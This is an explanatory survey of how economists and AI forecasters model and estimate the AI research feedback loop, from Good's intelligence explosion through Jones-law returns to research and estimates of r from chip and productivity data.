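# Estimating the strength of the AI research feedback loop from historical data

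## What is the feedback loop, and how was it argued about before there were data?

The AI research feedback loop is the process in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. The loop already exists in some form, because AI companies use their models to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. Writers have discussed it since the 1960s, mostly under the names "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and for most of that time they had no measurements on which to base their arguments.

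People disagree about how strong the loop is. A weak loop adds something to the progress human researchers would have made anyway, while a strong enough one produces a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising even if the number of human researchers and the stock of computing hardware stay fixed. A version that runs on better AI software alone is called a software intelligence explosion, though some authors reserve that term for models in which progress becomes infinite in finite time. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, explains that the software-only version gets so much attention because it would not have to wait for physical manufacturing and because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware.

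### How the loop works

Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of a model that can write and debug code for experiments, alongside its human staff. Together they find an improvement, perhaps a better network design or a cleaner way of preparing data, that reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The company can then train a stronger model on the same chips, or build a model about as good as the old one that costs less to run, and run more copies. According to Forethought, OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly of the second kind. Either way, the company starts the next round with more research capacity.

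The feedback loop raises algorithmic efficiency, written A, which doubles when the computing power needed for a fixed result halves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches it by a factor of 700, so A rose 700-fold by this measure. Progress was slower in image recognition, where OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train a system to a set level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

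Researchers often state such growth in log points per year, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A 700-fold gain over seven years is a factor of about 2.55 a year, or 0.94 log points, and the 44-fold gain comes to 0.54. Log points are convenient because, unlike percentages, they can be added to find the combined growth. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year (200% growth) and the company doubles its chips (100% growth), the combined effect is sixfold, or 1.79 log points, which is the sum of 1.10 and 0.69.

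The loop uses computing power in three ways. Training compute produces the models that a company releases, experimental compute runs research trials, and inference compute runs the finished models, including the copies that do research. A company with 100,000 chips might use 30,000 for training, 50,000 for experiments and 20,000 for running AI researchers. If each copy needs two chips, the company has 10,000 AI researchers with five experimental chips each. If an improvement then halves the number of chips each copy needs, the company can run 20,000 AI researchers, but each has only two and a half chips for experiments. How much research speeds up depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

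Economists describe such dependences with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in one input causes, with the other inputs fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, 1% more input gives about 0.5% more output, and doubling the input gives 41% more. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one low elasticity can make the whole loop weak. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency made models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability raised the pace of algorithmic improvement by 0.8%, then 1% more efficiency would raise that pace by 0.4%.

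### From Good's explosion to Yudkowsky's returns

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for the feedback loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

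The conclusion also needs a premise about the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the next improvement is 5%, the one after that is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but performance levels off about 21% above its starting point. If the improvements are instead 10%, 11%, 12% and so on, there is an explosion. Good gave no reason to expect the second series rather than the first. Cunningham and colleagues cite his argument as one that treats full automation of AI research as sufficient for an explosion. They object that diminishing returns, or a shortage of some input that AI cannot replace, can still prevent it.

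Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the best-known proponent of a sudden intelligence explosion, addressed the missing premise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI's ability to think grows when it uses that ability to improve itself. The philosopher David Chalmers had already stated one possible answer, which nobody had tested. Under his "proportionality thesis", a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

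Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k further neutrons. At k = 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes; below one, it would have levelled off. A small fraction of the neutrons arrived with a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew enough physics to calculate all this beforehand. No one could calculate an equivalent k for AI, and Yudkowsky set out people's beliefs about it as three scenarios.

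- **k below one, a "fizzle".** Most search problems need exponentially more computing for each linear gain, so an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only log(w). Reinvesting barely helps: with w = 1,000 the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915.
- **k slightly above one, a "combustion".** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades with clever people reinvesting what they discover, and a change from carbon to silicon gives no reason to expect anything else.
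- **k far above one, an explosion.** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed for the step before. Humans, moreover, have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, and an AI could.

Each scenario extends a fact to a case where nobody had checked it. The fizzle assumes that AI research behaves like searching a chess tree, and the explosion assumes that evolution, which used neither foresight nor engineering, shows how hard it is to engineer a better mind. Yudkowsky, who leaned towards the explosion, acknowledged that the evidence conflicted. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in rating, but chess software had improved so much that a program on an ordinary processor outrated IBM's Deep Blue by about 500 points with roughly a fifth of the computing speed. The number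 of scientific papers grew exponentially while, in Yudkowsky's view, the pace of real change hardly did. Yudkowsky concluded that these cases describe different kinds of investment, and that picking a favourite one as the model for AI proves nothing.

The paper's most instructive example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of what chips can do. Suppose engineers working at a constant speed double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the engineers themselves then run on the chips, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the speed reaches infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast, and it ignores the possibility that each doubling is harder than the last. The paper calls the way difficulty changes with progress the difficulty curve, and grants that it is hard to observe directly, because historical data show how fast engineers moved along the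 curve but not its shape.

Yudkowsky countered that a difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers should have made slower-than-exponential progress in chips. That would follow if the engineers' total effort had stayed constant, but Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of processors. If effort grows fast enough, chips can improve exponentially even along a difficulty curve steep enough to stop a feedback loop. The argument therefore depends on how fast effort grew compared with chip performance. Yudkowsky's one relevant observation was that computing power doubled in less time than investment did, which favours an explosion, at least for hardware. There was no such comparison for AI software.

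Yudkowsky asked each side to write down its position as a growth curve that relates cumulative investment to output, and then to say which curves the historical record rules out.

### The dispute over a sudden jump

Yudkowsky's main opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their long exchange ("foom" is slang for an AI that suddenly shoots ahead). Hanson also expected growth to speed up, and his earlier work on an economy in which computers can replace skilled workers had produced doubling times for world output of between a month and a year. But he disputed the idea that a single system would pull away from everyone else. Yudkowsky attributes the "combustion" scenario to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In this scenario, any one AI contributes only a tiny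 share of the world's progress in computer science, so the economy as a whole sets the pace, and growth picks up gradually as AI labour becomes cheaper. The tiny share is an assertion, though a reasonable description of any one research group in 2013. It is an empirical question whether it stays true of a company that can run a very large number of AI researchers on its own chips. Hanson's side had no figure for it, just as Yudkowsky's side had none for k.

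Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, continued the gradualist case in a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output most recently took about 19 years to double, so a four-year doubling would already mean growth roughly five times as fast. The post's central argument is that many developers compete to make AI useful, so before any system transforms research, a slightly worse one will nearly do so. Christiano also disputed the evidence from evolution, arguing that chimpanzees are bad at technology partly because natural selection was never optimising them for it. The apparent leap from apes to humans is therefore weak evidence about a field where everyone is trying to improve the relevant ability from the start.

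Christiano held this view with some reserve; Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. His argument assumed that progress would be smooth, which requires weaker AI systems to contribute noticeably to research well before strong ones arrive. In 2018 there was almost nothing to measure that could test this. Smooth progress also doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, because the returns to research determine how steep the curve gets. Tom Davidson, whose model comes up below, observed in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that progress can be continuous and still very fast, and he put the chance of a continuous takeoff lasting under a year at about 15%.

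### The form that economics supplied

Economists had been working on nearly the same problem without AI. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of innovation in which the flow of new ideas depends on the amount of research labour and the stock of existing ideas. Earlier discoveries speed up research by giving researchers better tools, but also slow it down by using up the ideas that are easiest to find. In the industries that economists have examined since, from agriculture to semiconductors, the second effect has been stronger, so steady progress has required ever more researchers.

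The Jones law gave the debate about AI an equation it had lacked, in which Yudkowsky's difficulty curve is a parameter. Anyone with records of research effort and algorithmic efficiency can try to estimate that parameter. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added AI to this kind of growth theory and derived the conditions under which automation makes growth accelerate or even explode.

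One substitution turns the equation into a model of the feedback loop. Once AI does all the research, research effort equals the efficiency of the AI systems multiplied by the stock of computing power that runs them, so the equation's output becomes its input. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sets out this substitution in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and warns that it counts only thinking. If progress also needs experiments, and better software does not make them much cheaper, the simple model makes an acceleration look more likely than it is.

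Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was the early formal model of AI takeoff that put a number on every part of the feedback loop. Davidson describes it as one possible quantitative framework for Yudkowsky's paper. The central quantity is effective compute, the product of software quality and physical computing power, so a tenfold gain in algorithms counts the same as ten times the chips. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of software, computation per dollar, and dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson guessed that going from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute, with anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

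How fast the world crosses that distance depends on the returns to research. Davidson fitted Jones-type equations to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending was accompanied by about 5 doublings of computation per dollar in hardware and about 1.25 doublings of efficiency in software. If cumulative software spending grows by 0.25 log points a year, software efficiency grows by about 0.31 log points a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

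Automation then feeds back into research. When AI takes over half the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. With abundant AI labour on the automated half, output rises further, up to eightfold based on Davidson's guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit it. In the best-guess scenario, the crossing takes about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about 5 years if it does a growing share. When Davidson varied all the uncertain inputs together, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

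The wide range shows how little the data constrained the estimates. The software estimate, which matters most for a loop running on fixed hardware, was among the weakest. Davidson called the estimate of past spending "shaky" and assumed that algorithms for general AI had doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. The software estimate is essentially the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of spending, so halving the doubling time to 1.25 years, with the same spending, would have doubled the estimate from 1.25 to 2.5. This is still an improvement on the earlier debate, because a critic can find the number, replace it and see how the result changes.

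The debate that began with Good can now be put as a measurable question, which is whether AI research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of research. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and the one after that comes sooner still. If it takes three times as much, it arrives in one and a half times the time, and progress slows. This assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work, which is optimistic.

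## Which number decides whether AI research speeds itself up?

The answer depends on how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it, and on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. The Jones law combines the two in one equation:

g_A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, in log points per year. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI systems doing research, and computing power for experiments. The other symbols are constants that describe how research works in a given field.

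The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, measures how much a larger effort speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.6, or 1.52, if λ = 0.6, because some of the added researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β, the difficulty parameter, measures how fast improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, with research effort unchanged, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 2^(−0.5), or 71%, of what it was. The constant θ sets the overall pace but does not affect whether growth speeds up or slows down.

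*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that older theories of growth are special cases of this equation. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, β is zero and λ is one, so ideas never get harder to find and a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential progress indefinitely. When β is above zero, percentage growth slows over time if research effort is fixed. At β = 0.5, A eventually grows with the square of time, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

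Exponential progress therefore needs a growing research effort. To keep the growth rate constant while A doubles, research effort R must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r), where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2, and R must grow by a factor of 1.78 each time A doubles. In steady growth, A doubles r times for each doubling of R (1.2 times in this example), which is why people try to infer r from historical growth rates.

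### When AI supplies the research effort

So far, research effort has come from outside the equation. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in the place of R, and absorbing the number of chips into θ, gives

g_A = θ · A^(−β) · A^λ = θ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends only on A, and the sign of λ − β determines what happens to it:

- If r is below one, β is larger than λ, and the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress fades, although A never stops growing altogether.
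- If r is exactly one, the exponent is zero and A grows exponentially at a steady rate.
- If r is above one, the growth rate rises with A, which is a self-sustaining acceleration.

The threshold is r = 1 because doubling A exactly doubles the research effort. At r = 1.2, keeping up the pace takes 1.78 times the effort, so there is some to spare. At r = 0.8, it takes 2.38 times the effort, which is more than the doubling supplies.

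Steady growth seems to require a coincidence, since r would have to be exactly one. Forethought suggests that people could still produce it by adding barriers when progress feels too fast and removing them when it feels too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic. Policy would then keep growth steady, whatever the value of r.

Substituting A for R relies on strong assumptions. The compute needed to run models must fall as fast as the compute needed to train them, and there must be enough chips for experiments. Researchers must also be interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can match any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under that last assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's best scientists.

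### Why the ratio does not give the speed

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, about 7%, each time A doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−0.1), about 93%, of the time of the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the next three take 5.6, 5.2 and 4.9 months. Because the times shrink by a constant proportion, even an endless series of them has a finite total:

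6 months / (1 − 2^(−0.1)) ≈ 90 months, or about 7.5 years

In the model, A becomes infinite at that point.

Now let λ be 0.3 and β be 0.25. The ratio r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, and the total is about 14.7 years. In both examples, a doubling of A supplies about 12% more research effort than is needed to keep the pace constant. This surplus speeds up research by 7% at λ = 0.6 but by only 3.5% at λ = 0.3, because the extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work.

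The following table applies the same calculation to other values, always with a first doubling of six months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 107% | 7.0 years | no finite total |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 5.0 years | no finite total |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 97% | 4.3 years | 14.7 years |
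| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 89% | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |

Progress doesn't change abruptly when r crosses one. Ten doublings make A about a thousand times as large, and they take 7.0 years with r somewhat below one and 3.7 years with r somewhat above it. The difference is real but much smaller than the words "fizzle" and "explosion" suggest. The length of the first doubling can matter more. If it took one month instead of six, all the times in the table would shrink to a sixth, so 7.5 years would become 15 months.

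The last row of the table uses λ = 1, as Forethought does. Forethought defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative total of research doubles, but the two definitions agree at λ = 1. In Erdil and colleagues' solution of the Jones law, A^β rises linearly with the sum of all past research effort, with each moment's effort counted as R^λ. When λ is one, this sum is total research, and doubling it eventually multiplies A by 2^(1/β). When λ is below one, a short burst of research by many people achieves less than the same number of hours spread over a longer time, so total hours are not enough to predict progress.

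### A condition for loops of any shape

In the simple model, better algorithms help research only by increasing the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers more complicated loops. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to everything it directly affects, and assign an elasticity to each arrow. They then find every path from A to the yearly improvement in A, multiply the elasticities along each path, and add up the products. If the total is more than one, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

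The total is the percentage by which the yearly improvement rises when A rises by 1%. Growth is the yearly improvement divided by A, so growth speeds up only if the improvement rises by a larger percentage than A does.

In the earlier example, the elasticity is 0.5 from efficiency to capability and 0.8 from capability to the yearly improvement, so the loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Efficiency also affects the yearly improvement directly, because existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find new ones. The elasticity of this direct path is 1 − β in the Jones law, or 0.5 if β is 0.5. The total is 0.9, which is below 1, so growth fades. If the elasticity from efficiency to capability were 0.75, the total would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and growth would accelerate.

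The r threshold follows as a special case. When AI does all the research on fixed chips, 1% more efficiency gives 1% more research effort, and 1% more effort gives λ% more improvement. That path contributes 1 × λ and the direct path 1 − β. The condition is then

(1 − β) + λ > 1

which means that λ is greater than β, or that r is above one. The left-hand side appears in other work under a confusing name. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. Ord's number has the same threshold of one, but it is 1.1 for the example with λ = 0.6 and 1.05 for the one with λ = 0.3, where λ/β is 1.2 in both.

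Provided β is above zero, the general condition can also take the form of a product:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The simple model assumes that two elasticities, the response of capability to efficiency and the response of research effort to capability, multiply to one. If they multiply to 0.8, perhaps because the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, then r = 1.2 gives a total of only 0.96 and progress fades, because r now has to exceed 1.25. The product could also be greater than one, if better algorithms made AI researchers more able as well as more numerous. The scale used to measure capability doesn't affect the product, because a scale on which capability responds twice as strongly to efficiency is also one on which research effort responds half as strongly to capability. Cunningham and colleagues use this form for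 a rough calibration, which suggests that the loop has so far been too weak to sustain an acceleration.

Simple addition is no longer enough when several quantities build up at once and help each other grow, such as algorithms that make models cheaper to train and algorithms that make them cheaper to run. Suppose that 1% more progress in either field raises the yearly improvement in that field by 0.8% and in the other field by 0.3%. Alone, each field's progress would slow, because 0.8 is below one. But when both advance by 1%, each field's yearly improvement rises by 1.1%, so the two accelerate together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for whole networks of this kind, including the economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. When the fields differ in strength, the dominant eigenvalue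 of the table of elasticities replaces 1.1 as the number to compare with one.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to infinite growth within six years. That result depends on the calibrated values, but it shows why a model of the software loop alone may understate growth when hardware and investment also respond.

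### Automation, acceleration and infinity

Discussions of recursive self-improvement often conflate three outcomes that are distinct in the equations: full automation of research, self-sustaining acceleration, and infinite growth in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish full automation from the ability to automate. AI might match human researchers at the same cost while companies kept employing people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

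Full automation makes research effort proportional to A, but it does not make r greater than one. It may well cause a large jump in speed, because a company could suddenly run far more AI researchers than it had human ones. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. Forethought estimated very roughly in 2025 that the leading systems were already gaining a similar amount each year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. With r = 3 and the same first month, the following doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so the first month alone does not show whether progress will speed up or slow down.

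In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) questions whether r above one would be enough for an explosion, even after full automation. The Jones law assumes that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however large the effort already is, so enough researchers could achieve any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test improvements in sequence. He therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology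 itself improves, there is still a slower explosion. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In this model, r above one is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs. Hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises, so the argument weakens the inference from r to an explosion without showing that it fails.

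Acceleration doesn't require full automation either. Suppose people still do part of the research, and 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by 0.5%. If AI labour grows in proportion to A, the threshold for r is 2 instead of 1. Research in a field with r above 2 would accelerate even if its human staff didn't grow.

Growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite at a finite date. Under the Jones law, if λ and β stay constant and r is above one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Ord shows that this result comes from the form of the equation. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, growth still accelerates without limit, but A stays finite at every date. The doubling times then shrink roughly like 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months (six divided by one, two, three and four),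 and their sum grows without limit as more doublings are added.

This second kind of growth can be faster for a long time. Its doublings are shorter than those in the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 until about the sixtieth doubling, when A has grown by a factor of a billion billion. Whether a curve reaches infinity therefore depends on a part of the curve that nobody will observe. Ord makes a similar point that if monthly growth were 10%, then 20%, then 30%, progress would be accelerating, but A would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Reaching infinity would also require the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero, which is unlikely because training runs and experiments take time.

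An acceleration can also end because the elasticities change. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that step may speed up for a while, but even if the step eventually needs no computing power, A only doubles. The total elasticity is above one during the spurt and falls below one as the other step takes up nearly all the computing power still needed.

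Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite in reality. In the worked example, A becomes infinite after 7.5 years, so at some point before then λ, β or the equation itself must stop describing AI research. We cannot tell from r how much A would have grown by that time.

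## How is that number estimated from past research?

To estimate r for a field, a researcher needs to know how fast the field's technology improved and how much research went into it. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model is the source of the Jones law, and three other economists collected this data for many fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2017; final version 2020). The paper tested whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate, as Romer's growth model implies. Most later discussion of r starts from this paper.

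Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as a field's yearly growth rate divided by its number of researchers. They tested whether it stays constant, as it does in Romer's model, and found that it fell in almost every field they examined.

Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of such people that the budget could have hired. Unlike a head count, this measure gives less weight to weaker researchers, because they earn less. It also counts spending on equipment as though it had paid for more people.

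### Computer chips and the whole economy

The paper's main example is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is 0.35 log points a year. Over the same period the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold.

That sounds like bad news for a feedback loop, but r comes out high:

g_R = ln(18) / 43 ≈ 0.067

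r ≈ 0.35 / 0.067 ≈ 5.2

Counting doublings gives the same answer. Transistor numbers doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistor numbers. This quantifies Yudkowsky's observation that computing power doubled faster than the investment in it.

For the whole United States economy, the measure of output is total factor productivity, the amount produced from a given quantity of labour and capital. It grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5% a year. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is one and estimated β at 3.4 in the 2017 version and 3.1 in the published one, which makes r about 0.3. The economy therefore needed about three doublings of research effort for each doubling of productivity.

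Research productivity fell at similar rates for chips (6.8% a year) and the economy (5.3%), yet r differs by a factor of about 17. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity in chips fell quickly because demand for better chips drew in researchers so fast, not because the field was unusually difficult. Chips have the lowest positive β among the cases they studied. For crops, most estimates of β lie between 2.5 and 7.2, which puts r between 0.14 and 0.4, although by one measure research on cotton became more productive. For publicly traded companies, whose output Bloom and colleagues measured by growth in sales, employment and similar figures, r lies between roughly 0.6 and 1.1.

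The value of r for chips depends on which companies' research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the rise in effort fell from 18-fold to 8-fold, which gives an r of 7.2. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise and an r of 2.6. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth greatly exaggerates the growth of the field. All these values are far above one, but they differ by a factor of almost three even though the historical data on chips are exceptionally good.

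### What critics say about the data

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, arguing that the count of chip researchers leaves out so much that a few plausible corrections could reverse the result. They started from the 18-fold rise and removed research unrelated to semiconductors, which left an 8-fold rise. They halved this because semiconductors have found many uses besides processors, then divided by four in case the most talented people had moved to software, which eliminated the rise. A last correction, for companies becoming slow and bureaucratic as they age, produced a fall by half.

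Guzey and colleagues themselves considered it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling had stayed constant. They were arguing that the estimate is fragile. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone really believes that the world had as many researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the economics newsletter What's New Under the Sun, calculated that for mismeasurement to explain everything, the share of semiconductor research aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would have to have fallen from 100% to about 5%.

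For the feedback loop, the direction of the error matters more than whether the decline in research productivity disappears. If research effort grew more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimated, r was higher than 5.2. If effort rose only 4-fold, r would be about 11. Missing inputs, such as ideas from materials science, can instead make the estimate of r too high, because the calculation includes progress that came from work outside chip research. Bloom and colleagues note that ideas from other fields would make chip research look more productive, so they cannot explain the decline.

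Guzey and colleagues also objected to the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, chip research became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014. This is a serious problem for a paper about ideas, but less so for an estimate of r. In the Jones law with λ = 1, a team that adds a fixed percentage each year has β = 0, and one that adds a fixed amount has β = 1. Chips have a β of 0.2, and r is the same whether one describes that as ideas getting harder or easier to find.

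The objection to total factor productivity is harder to answer. It fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. It is affected by recessions and by how efficiently an economy allocates workers and capital, and it barely reflects free products such as Wikipedia. Erdil and colleagues cite two sets of estimates of its growth in China since 1978, one of 3.6% a year and the other near zero. The low r for the American economy is therefore weak evidence about r for AI software.

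A different measure of output can even reverse the trend. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of patents American companies obtain per unit of research input has risen, while the companies' growth, after controlling for growth in their patents, has declined. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (Porter and Stern, 2000) studied patents across rich countries and found that research productivity rises in proportion to a country's own stock of ideas, which corresponds to a β of about zero. However, a change in the law can raise patent counts without any change in research. Patent counts also don't measure how fast efficiency improves, which a model of AI progress requires.

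### Why dividing growth rates works, and when it fails

The calculation for chips used the ratio of two growth rates. To see where it comes from, take the logarithm of the Jones law:

ln g_A = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln R

Now suppose that A and R each grow at a constant percentage rate, a situation that economists call balanced growth. The left side does not change over time, so the changes on the right must cancel:

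0 = −β · g_A + λ · g_R

Rearranging gives

r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. Davidson used it in the 2023 takeoff report. It requires only two average growth rates, which are often the only data available.

A technology also improves when research effort does not grow. If a team of fixed size has worked for ten years on a new problem, A has risen but g_R is zero, so the naive method gives an infinite r. The method attributes all progress to growth in effort, though some of it would have happened without that growth. This can make r much too high in a young field, but it causes no error in balanced growth, because A has had time to settle into a fixed relation with effort. Erdil and colleagues show that the method also works outside balanced growth if effort rises throughout and λ is large, because recent effort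 then counts for far more than all earlier effort.

However, λ and β can't be estimated separately from data on balanced growth. For chips, λ = 1 with β = 0.19 predicts steady growth of 0.35 log points a year, but so does λ = 0.5 with β = 0.096, or any other pair with the same ratio, once θ is adjusted to match. Another century of equally steady data would not help. Forecasts need both values because r alone does not determine how fast an acceleration would be.

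Economists can separate the two parameters only when the pattern breaks. Suppose the number of chip researchers suddenly doubles, then keeps growing at its old rate. The growth rate of A immediately doubles if λ = 1, but rises by only 41% if λ = 0.5. A ends up equally far above its old path in both cases, but takes about twice as long to get there with λ = 0.5, so economists can tell the two cases apart by observing the years after the break.

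How many observations does this take? Solving the Jones law for the period between two dates gives

A₂^β − A₁^β = β · θ · (the sum of R^λ over the period)

Each pair of consecutive dates gives one such equation. Solving for the three unknowns, λ, β and θ, requires at least three equations, and therefore at least four observations of A, along with data on effort throughout. This is enough only if the law holds exactly. If chance also affects progress, the size of the random variation is a fourth unknown and requires a fifth observation. But for many kinds of software, the only published figure is one average growth rate over a decade or two.

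### Regression and the problem of parallel trends

With more data, a researcher can fit the logarithmic form of the Jones law by ordinary linear regression. This means computing the growth rate of A over each short period, taking its logarithm, and finding the values of λ and β that best predict it from the logarithms of A and R. Erdil and colleagues consider this a useful first step if two conditions are met.

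A has to rise in every period because the method takes the logarithm of its growth, and zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so the method cannot use that series without adjustment.

The second condition is that A and R do not rise in parallel. If their correlation is ρ, the effective number of observations for separating λ from β is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². In the American data of Bloom and colleagues, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 annual observations count as only about three. The ratio r can still be estimated, because the naive method uses parallel trends.

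This may be one reason why older estimates disagree so much. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* reviewed earlier regressions in 2022. The values it lists for the effect of research effort, which corresponds to λ, range from 0.10 to 0.85. Those for the effect of existing ideas correspond to a β from about 1 down to −0.4, where a negative β means that ideas become easier to find. The regressions also cover different countries and measure output differently, so parallel trends may not explain the whole spread.

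### Adding chance to the equation

The third method, maximum likelihood, assumes that A^β changes in each period by a partly random amount that follows the Jones law on average. The researcher then finds the values of λ, β and the other parameters that make the observed history most probable. Unlike the regression, this method can handle years in which A falls.

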